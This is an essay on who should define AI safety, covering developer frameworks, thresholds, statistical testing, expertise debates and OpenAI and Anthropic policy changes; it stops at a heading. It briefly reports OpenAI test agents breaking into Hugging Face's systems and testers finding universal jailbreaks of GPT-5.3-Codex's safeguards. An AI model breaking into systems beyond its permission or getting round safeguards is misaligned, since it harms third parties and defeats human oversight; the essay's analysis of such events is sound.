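# Who should define AI safety: developers, regulators or other outsiders?

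## What is being defined, and who does the defining?

Lawmakers and AI companies mostly use "AI safety" to mean the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The handful of companies that train the most capable systems test them before release and publish documents on the dangers they look for. Governments have also started to legislate. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced models. Before anyone can call a system safe or unsafe, somebody has to decide what those words cover, which tests are relevant and what a company must disclose. People disagree sharply about whether the company that built the system or an outsider should make those decisions.

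At the federal level in the United States, AI companies mostly define safety for now. On 29 September 2026, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the company leaders had drafted the principles. President Trump said the firms would be "policing each other". Deadlines followed in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company will therefore write its own standards, and may well hire its auditor a month before they exist.

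### Vocabulary, frameworks and the regulatory interface

People debating who should define AI safety often conflate three powers that different bodies can hold: power over vocabulary, over frameworks, and over the regulatory interface, meaning what companies report, to whom and in what form.

The term "frontier model" loosely means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) adds danger to the definition, describing frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Legislators want something they can count, and have often settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53, California's 2025 transparency act, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing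 the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models his company released in 2026 stayed under that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. A model can therefore be at the frontier in the ordinary sense without meeting California's definition. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching the legal duties to large developers rather than to particular models or their uses.

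The meaning of "incident" is just as unclear. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June proposal for a federal law, would have developers report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, that excludes an accident with a model still being tested. The following month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Whether a developer must report such an event could depend on the word "deployed".

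Whoever sorts harms into categories also decides which of them get a regulator's attention. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a special industry-funded body for frontier AI and would leave more familiar harms largely to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that a company drawing this line is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

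Whoever controls a safety framework decides which risks, thresholds and tests count. A safety framework is a document a developer publishes to explain which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A threshold is the level of capability, compute or harm at which a duty or safeguard begins to apply. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. The companies worry about much the same things, chiefly biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, but they do not share a scale. Four of them use the word "high" as follows.

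| Developer | Risks covered | What a "high" rating leads to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Security controls and safeguards |
| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks | No release |
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy | Further review and mitigations |
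| Naver | Loss of control, misuse | No deployment |

A reader can learn little from a "high risk" rating without knowing whose framework it comes from. Explicit quantitative risk thresholds, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, would help, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers' frameworks typically lack them. xAI and Magic do set numerical cut-offs, but these are for benchmark scores, which measure what a model can do rather than how likely anyone is to come to harm.

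Legislation also draws on company frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American and international measures up to June 2026, reports that the most pro-regulatory state bills failed, while more modest ones, which mirror industry practice, became law. Developers are still proposing new thresholds, and scientists at two companies are working out in public essays what a limit on AI development should be based on. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and describing three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

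The regulatory interface gets less attention than the other two powers, perhaps because it seems administrative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the public three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. These measures are informative, but Anthropic chose them. The form of a disclosure matters as much as its subject. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit evaluator, had unusually deep access and could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That may be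 a good reason, but the public still cannot check METR's conclusions.

Documentation can even gain legal weight. When a law sets a general requirement and nobody has published a detailed standard, the company has to describe in its own words how it complies. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that this description "tends to become the operational meaning of the regulation", because courts and regulators will have little else to consult.

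### One judgement, step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Someone has to choose which harms a definition of AI safety prioritizes. Developers chose a class of severe risks in their frameworks, and state legislators have since written laws about the same class. Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks put less emphasis on other harms, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. Advocacy groups exert most of their influence on this choice, by lobbying and drafting their own rules.

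The next thing to define is the tolerable level of risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Its example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy such weapons. This threshold is set in words, and it leaves open how much help is too much and how many people would have to benefit from it. Developers mostly answer those questions themselves. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in the summer of 2026 that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. A blueprint from ARI (2026) would have federal minimum standards define "adequately".

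Someone must also define the test. In one design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices attempt a simulated version of the core steps in an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much access raises the success rate. Whoever designs the trial, usually the developer, must decide which steps to simulate, who counts as a novice and how well the simulation represents a real attack. European standards bodies were supposed to settle comparable questions in harmonised standards for the high-risk uses of AI listed in the AI Act, such as hiring and border control, but they missed their August 2025 deadline.

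The developer's staff normally run the test as well, though outsiders take part. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluates models before release in partnership with developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute also works with them. Outside evaluators such as METR do some of this work when a company gives them access.

Interpreting an evaluation result is separate from producing it. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that further evaluation would show their new models to be past a threshold, so they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. Someone else could have concluded from the same data that the threshold had not been crossed, because nobody had shown that it had. The developer usually interprets the results, and bringing in an outsider does not make the evidence clearer. Much of the redacted evidence in the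 Anthropic assessment had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported significant uncertainty among both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers.

Finally, the developer usually decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. In June 2026, however, federal officials in effect limited where Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

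In much of the world, a developer can still take all of these steps alone, from naming the danger to clearing its own product. Each step could also go to a different party, and an outsider who gains a role in one does not automatically gain a say in the others. For instance, an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework has no say in what the framework covers.

### Outsiders and non-experts

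Whether an organization's staff understand an AI system depends on whom it hires, not on whether it built the system. People often confuse the two, as in the warning by Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google, that "There's no one in government who can get it right", which Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* takes to be about AI oversight.

A non-builder, meaning any body that judges or regulates AI systems it did not make, may employ many engineers. METR's staff are technical, and so is much of the work at the British and American institutes. On some questions the non-builder may know more than the builder. OpenAI itself writes that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The person who best knows which steps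 in making a biological weapon would be hard for an amateur may work in a government laboratory and never have trained a model. Schmidt's worry still has some basis when it comes to present capacity. OpenAI also argues that building up CAISI's technical expertise has to come before any major new duties, which suggests that CAISI does not yet have enough.

The people who make safety decisions inside a developer need not be technical. Under Nvidia's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a model at the fourth of five risk levels needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from a business unit leader. At the fifth level, approval comes from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. A policy team or board may likewise have no member who could run the evaluations it relies on.

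Expertise also comes in more than one kind, so engineers don't automatically rank highest. Just Security's article describes two communities. People with a background in computer science ask how systems fail and how to measure risk before deployment, while people with legal training ask who is responsible when something goes wrong and what process someone is owed before a decision affects them. A rule about AI usually needs both kinds of expertise, but few people have both.

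### Four positions

Schmidt thinks developers should define the terms. "I would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries," he said, arguing that nobody in government could do it properly. The companies themselves have since taken a milder position. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, says Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry-led standards alongside government oversight.

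Others would give the job to independent technical experts. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to vet frontier models before release. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) compares it to FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Technical experts would staff the body, industry would fund it and the US government would oversee it, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), so it is fair to question how independent the experts would be.

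ARI holds that public authorities should define the terms. It says developers' expertise should inform the rules, but that "the final authority to set and enforce standards must be the government" and that those who might gain from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them.

The remaining position is to divide power by type of decision. OpenAI has published a detailed version, in which elected governments would set the rules, CAISI would test the most capable models and recommend mitigations, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would carry out periodic reviews. Developers would still decide whether to release their models.

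Developers also disagree widely among themselves about who should be able to stop a release, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compared the policy statements of five developers. Anthropic asks for a new agency with the power to block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Microsoft, in a 2023 document, wanted a regulator that would license models for deployment. Google prefers that developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body, and Meta rejects any review before release.

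## Which parts of a safety judgement need technical knowledge?

OpenAI's proposal to divide power by type of decision can work only if people can tell which decisions are technical. The natural division is between facts and values. Engineers find out how often a system fails, and somebody else decides whether that is too often. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can separate the two, mostly using examples about drugs, vaccines and poisons. Their debate suggests that the division is worth making, but some value judgements will remain in the technical work, where outsiders will struggle to notice them.

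### Inductive risk

Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. An inspector needs to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. That difference comes from a moral view about which mistakes matter, not from chemistry or metallurgy. Carl Hempel, another philosopher, later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and the argument now goes by that name.

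Rudner's argument was about how scientists accept and reject hypotheses, not about whether they are biased. Other people had pointed out that scientists choose their subjects for personal reasons, and defenders of value-free science could reply that such choices come before the science starts. They can't give that reply to Rudner, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of the science itself. For example, someone who tests at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect. Statisticians use that level by custom, and a stricter or looser one would be just as scientific. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He was most interested in whether anyone had consciously asked that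 question.

### A failure rate, worked through

Suppose that an AI system produces some specified harmful output with probability d each time someone uses it. It passes a single test with probability 1 − d, so the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − d)^n. Evaluators who want to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below d need enough clean tests that a system failing at rate d would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

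(1 − d)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − d) is about −d when d is small, n must be at least about 3/d. For 99% confidence, the minimum is about 4.6/d. The last column below assumes that people use the system 100 million times a day and that it fails exactly as often as the limit allows.

| Tolerated failure rate (d) | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Failures per day |
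|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 1 |

Even a limit of one failure per 100,000 uses would allow a thousand failures a day in a system used 100 million times a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than once a day on average would take about 300 million tests without a failure, as many as three days of real use.

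An engineer can work out what each row requires, but choosing a row is not an engineering question. The right value of d depends on the harm. A thousand badly translated menus a day would bother hardly anyone, while a thousand replies encouraging suicidal people to kill themselves would be intolerable. The confidence level is also a choice, and setting it higher harms some people. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 uses, a system that fails once in 2,000 is twice as safe as required, but it would have about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. Requiring no failures in testing would therefore keep many acceptable systems from people they could help, while a looser requirement would let more unsafe systems through.

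Somebody also has to decide whose harm counts, because the failure rate for one group can be much higher than the average. If children account for 1% of all uses but suffer all the failures, an overall rate of one in 100,000 means a rate of one in 1,000 for children. Evaluators who report only the overall figure have made a moral choice, perhaps without realising it.

Other inputs are technical. The formula assumes independent tests, but 3,000 prompts may be 30 prompts reworded a hundred times each. If all the versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, evaluators have run only 30 independent tests, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate is below roughly one in ten. Estimating how much the versions overlap takes knowledge of how such models behave, and so does judging whether the tests resemble real use. Judging this is especially hard for deliberate misuse, because attackers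 don't choose prompts at random and can keep reusing one that works.

The choices and the technical inputs depend on each other. A regulator who sets the limit d without asking what testers can measure may pick one that nobody can ever show a system meets.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI systems using this division of labour. A public authority would set the tolerable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to, and the developer would then test the system against them. Levy and Perl write that setting the rate "cannot be accomplished by engineers or left to self-certification". They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. But they think regulators should set the range of inputs jointly with developers, who know which inputs the system is likely to receive.

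Their other example is aviation, which tolerates one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They say this figure came from decades of expert deliberation as well as public commitment. The example is therefore good evidence that nobody can calculate a tolerable rate, but weaker evidence that experts should stay out of choosing it.

Levy and Perl test models with a statistical method that needs no access to their internals. In their example, an automatic braking system has to recognise pedestrians. Testers take a photograph, make many slightly altered copies with glare, scratches or noise, and record how close the system comes to a wrong answer on each. They fit a bell curve to those scores to estimate how often an alteration would cause an error. After repeating this for many photographs, they average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

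The braking case is an illustration with no measured results, and its target of one failure in a billion looks out of reach. The margin comes from a general bound called Hoeffding's inequality. Shrinking the margin to one in a billion at 99% confidence would take more than two billion billion photographs, even if the system handled all of them perfectly. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is very conservative and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The bell-curve assumption also often fails for language models given misspelt text, and the method leaves out deliberate attacks. The method is therefore least suited to the systems and dangers that frontier developers worry about most. These problems don't weaken the case for having someone other than the developer set the rate, since that case would apply to any method of measurement.

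### Can scientists report the odds and stop there?

If values enter only when someone declares a system safe, scientists could avoid them by declaring nothing. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, raised this objection to Rudner, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let other people decide what to do. For example, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but too low to justify vaccinating children. A scientist who only pronounces the batch good or bad will mislead either the doctor or the vet. If the scientist reports the probability, each of them can weigh it against what is at stake in their own case.

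Suppose a skater thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. By Jeffrey's arithmetic, if a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, the possible gain outweighs the possible loss by four to one, and the skater should go. If a soaking is ten times as bad, the loss outweighs the gain by ten to four, and the skater should stay off the ice. The decision changes even though the ice is the same. Developers therefore have a good reason to publish failure rates and test conditions instead of only a verdict of "safe", since a hospital and a games studio could then reach different conclusions from the same figures.

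Rudner had anticipated the objection. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.99, he wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99, and so has already decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

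The philosopher Heather Douglas, who has studied how scientists assess toxic chemicals, gave a more practical reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Whoever receives the final probability never sees most of those choices and cannot correct for them.

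Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They dosed rats for two years and looked for tumours, and regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The paper industry asked for the 1990 review, in which seven pathologists used a new classification meant to be clearer. They still disagreed and had to classify the slides by majority vote.

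A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all malignant will make it look more dangerous, and industry will pay for rules it did not need. After the 1990 count, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules. Hiding which dose each rat had received would normally limit the problem, but livers from the higher-dose groups were visibly damaged, so the pathologists could recognise them.

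Scientists also had to choose how to interpret the counts. With only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a one-percentage-point rise in cancer at the lowest dose. Some scientists assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose and took the lack of a visible effect as a sign of safety. Others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe threshold permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries, like the United States, that did not.

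The same thing can happen when evaluators test whether an AI model helps novices with the steps of making a biological weapon. Some novices will produce work that is half right, and a grader has to mark it as a success or a failure. Marking all the doubtful attempts as failures will usually make the model look less dangerous. A grader needs laboratory experience to recognise a doubtful attempt, but not to judge whether wrongly marking it a failure would be worse than wrongly marking it a success. Evaluators could publish the totals under both ways of marking and let someone else choose between them, which would preserve much of Jeffrey's proposal.

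They could not do that for every small decision, though, or the report would be unreadable. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, and defends a repaired version of it. She concludes that, for deep-seated pragmatic reasons, scientists who advise governments have to make value judgements.

Douglas argues that scientists can ignore the consequences of error when the chance of error is negligible, or when a mistake would affect nothing outside their own research. She also argues that values never count as evidence. Someone who fears a model may reasonably ask for stronger proof that it is safe, but neither that fear nor a developer's confidence changes how dangerous the model is.

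### Who counts as an expert?

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked how far outsiders should take part in technical decisions. They thought their field had shown that qualified scientists are not the only people with relevant knowledge, but that no one in it had worked out where participation should stop. Expertise would make no difference if everyone's opinion on a technical question counted equally.

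Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is the ability to discuss that work competently with those who do it. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may learn to talk physics well without being able to design an experiment. Collins and Evans do not require a certificate for either kind, and they give no credit for certificates in the wrong subject. They treat scientists as ordinary members of the public on questions outside the scientists' own speciality.

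Interactional expertise matters a great deal for organisations that don't build AI, because their staff can learn enough to question a developer's engineers without having trained a frontier model. Collins and Evans add that two groups can combine their knowledge as long as one understands the other's field well enough to discuss it, and that this group has to take responsibility for doing so. If a regulator cannot yet follow the machine learning, developers have to do more of the explaining.

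### Sheep farmers and AIDS activists

Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied how government scientists dealt with the local sheep farmers. In Collins and Evans's account of his work, the farmers had knowledge the scientists lacked about how their sheep lived on the hills and how rainwater behaved there, both of which affected how best to limit the contamination. They had also kept sheep near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant for decades. The scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice, and it is not clear that any of it entered the scientists' discussions.

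AIDS activists in San Francisco, the subject of a study by the sociologist Steven Epstein, got further. They wanted a say in how researchers ran clinical trials of treatments, and found they had to learn the language of the science to get one. Once they had, scientists admitted them to the central discussions. On this account, the activists changed who took part in the technical debate. But Collins and Evans would have liked them to be involved earlier, and mention the possible criticism that they got in only after adopting the manner, and perhaps the opinions, of the scientists.

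People often call such outsiders "lay experts". Collins and Evans dislike the phrase because the farmers were experts without certificates. They separate the farmers' knowledge from their rights by imagining that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained an owner's right to be heard, but no knowledge of sheep.

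Some people have comparable experience of AI. A nurse who has spent a year watching a diagnostic system misread patients may know things about its failures that the developer does not. A campaigner who has only read about the system lacks that experience, but could do as the activists did and learn enough to question its developers.

### Who chooses the question?

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relations between science and politics, objected in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) that experts should not be left to frame the question alone, as did Wynne in *Seasick on the Third Wave* (2003). Deciding who is qualified to answer a question does not settle who chose the question. Wynne (2008) later complained that Collins and Evans were among several critics who had misread his work, and asked whether such disputes are about expertise or about the public's "concerns and meanings".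 People who reject an official risk assessment may accept its figures but think it measures the wrong thing. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff had made a related case for public involvement. She lists framing first among the matters that governments should examine when they manage technology, followed by vulnerability, distribution and learning.

The objection has some force in AI evaluation. Testers might measure precisely how much a model helps an amateur build a weapon, while parents want to know what months of conversation with it do to a lonely teenager. Researchers can study both questions, and both require technical skill. But if the testers alone decide what to test, the parents may never get an answer, however good the testing is.

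Collins and Evans replied to their critics in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003), though part of the answer was already in their original paper. It separates a technical phase of decision-making from a political one. People with no special knowledge keep their rights in the political phase, either as citizens or because the decision affects them. In *The politics and policy of the Third Wave* (2010), Collins, Weinel and Evans argued against "technological populism" and urged decision-makers to ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable. Collins and Evans have since described their theory as a defence against both unrestrained suspicion of experts and excessive reliance on science.

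This is a good argument against settling measurements by a vote. It is weaker on framing, because technical skill gives nobody a special right to decide which technical questions are worth funding. Experts still need to be involved in framing, since the public may not know a danger exists until a specialist points it out. Jasanoff has more recently called for "more inclusive processes for framing policy questions", which leaves room for both experts and the public.

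### People without direct experience

To the extent that the farmers and activists succeeded as experts, they did so because of what they had lived through or studied. Their cases do not show that the general public can judge technical evidence, and Collins and Evans describe two occasions in 1984 when it could not.

In July of that year, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind it used to transport spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, invited television viewers to conclude that the method was safe. Other experts noticed that the organisers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Rails might have pierced the flask, and wheels might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse.

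In December, American officials crashed a remote-controlled airliner to test a fuel designed to reduce fires. Viewers saw the plane burn, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Specialists knew that the crash had been more violent than planned, that the fire was less severe than it looked and that some passengers could have escaped. After watching each test, people drew conclusions that the evidence did not support, once in favour of a technology and once against it. Collins and Evans would have left the interpretation to experts, including experts who represented environmental and safety groups.

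Political authority does not make up for missing knowledge. A *Nature* essay reposted by AIDSTruth discusses Thabo Mbeki's claim, as president of South Africa, that nobody had proved that antiretroviral drugs reduce mother-to-child transmission of HIV. According to the essay, Mbeki was right in logic, since some doubt always remains, but "wrong for all practical purposes". In Rudner's terms, he was asking for more certainty than the situation allowed. Waiting for proof was also a choice, and if the drugs worked, the delay would mean that more children contracted HIV.

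People without technical knowledge can still be good at judging a claim by its source, by considering whether the person making it has been unreliable before, contradicts themselves or has an obvious interest in being believed. Collins and Evans call this ability "discrimination". The Cumbrian farmers had dealt with the nuclear plant for years and trusted its statements less than a stranger would have. The television audience seems to have had some of this ability too. Few viewers could have known why the missing rails mattered, but many apparently found Marshall's assurances unconvincing.

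## What happens when developers set the terms?

Developers have a good claim to define AI safety because they usually learn about new dangers before anyone else. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the most serious of the company's thresholds for hacking ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had. Given suitable tools, Astra could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. Outsiders could not have discovered this without OpenAI's help, because they did not have the model.

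Developers can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, went from version 3.0 to 3.1 in under six weeks and had reached 3.4 by 8 July. California's rules take longer to change. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, a state department will advise legislators once a year on whether the law's definitions need updating. The legislators would then have to pass an amendment.

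Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, has argued that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports this view and says Ball is probably right that policymakers should not write the technical standards. The concession is notable because Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accuses several developers of breaking their promises.

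Developers may know more about their models than anyone else, but they can still know too little. When one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was not running its new monitoring on that model. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. By mid-August the company had made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system samples every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, using roughly 20% more computing. No legislature could have designed and imposed that requirement in a month, but OpenAI could have introduced it before the breach.

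### From threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that the company thinks could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area of capability has a High threshold, for capabilities that make existing dangers significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, for capabilities that could create a new kind of danger.

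A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI cannot safely try this on real targets, so it runs automated tests of related skills and sets the pass marks in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then uses the results to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or more evidence is needed.

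GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was the first the company treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past attacks that did severe harm had all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI used one benchmark for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor had fallen short on consistency, scoring 87% to GPT-5.3-Codex's 90%, so a slightly different pass mark could have given both models the same result. OpenAI acknowledged that a model could pass all three benchmarks without having High capability, but it applied the rating because it could not rule that capability out.

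OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, used other software to monitor conversations, and restricted accounts that looked dangerous. Testers then spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably defeat the safeguards, and found six that worked completely. The UK's AI Security Institute found one in only about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of prohibited requests when testers could try each one up to 200 times.

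OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its own testers found should not hold up the release, and its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The company argued that jailbreaks were hard to discover and that it could still catch people who used them. That may be right. Someone more cautious could have seen the same results as a reason to wait, but under the framework the decision belonged to OpenAI.

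The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI can also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. To do so, it must confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than its competitor. OpenAI makes those assessments itself, although it promises to share information supporting its claim to be more protective.

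The framework is strictest at the Critical threshold, where OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified any, and said it expected to update the framework before a model reached that threshold. It announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026, and on 1 September it rated Astra Critical under the existing thresholds. Developers may be able to revise a document in weeks, but OpenAI left this revision until it was nearly too late.

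### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, had a simple rule at its centre. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it, the company would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and Anthropic could not implement adequate protections. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contained no such commitment (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

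By Gallagher's account, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to stop work while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. But his account suggests that commercial pressure can affect how a developer measures a model's capabilities, as well as what it then decides to do. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to let developers establish the facts and have the public decide only questions of value.

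Removing the rule relieves some of that pressure, since a company can report a dangerous capability more freely when the report doesn't force it to stop. But the report may then have fewer consequences. The newer versions of Anthropic's policy loosen its commitments but give more space to risk reports and external review, which add ways for others to see what the company does. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic to reverse the change.

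In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and that it had warned it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. People who thought the company could not change its commitments were therefore mistaken. Jared Kaplan was blunter about competition, telling *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". So the promise failed for a reason that applies to any developer acting alone, however sincere.

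OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, leaving that risk to other company policies, but gave much more attention to misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. One outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes this as a great improvement but criticizes the sections on safeguards because they generally give no level of assurance.

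In a less conspicuous change in 2025, OpenAI reclassified long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It had been part of one of OpenAI's main risk categories and became a "research category", a label for capabilities that OpenAI thought it could not yet measure rigorously or that mattered mainly because they could weaken other safeguards. Ten months later, OpenAI's compliance with its framework depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

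### Do developers mean the same thing by a threshold?

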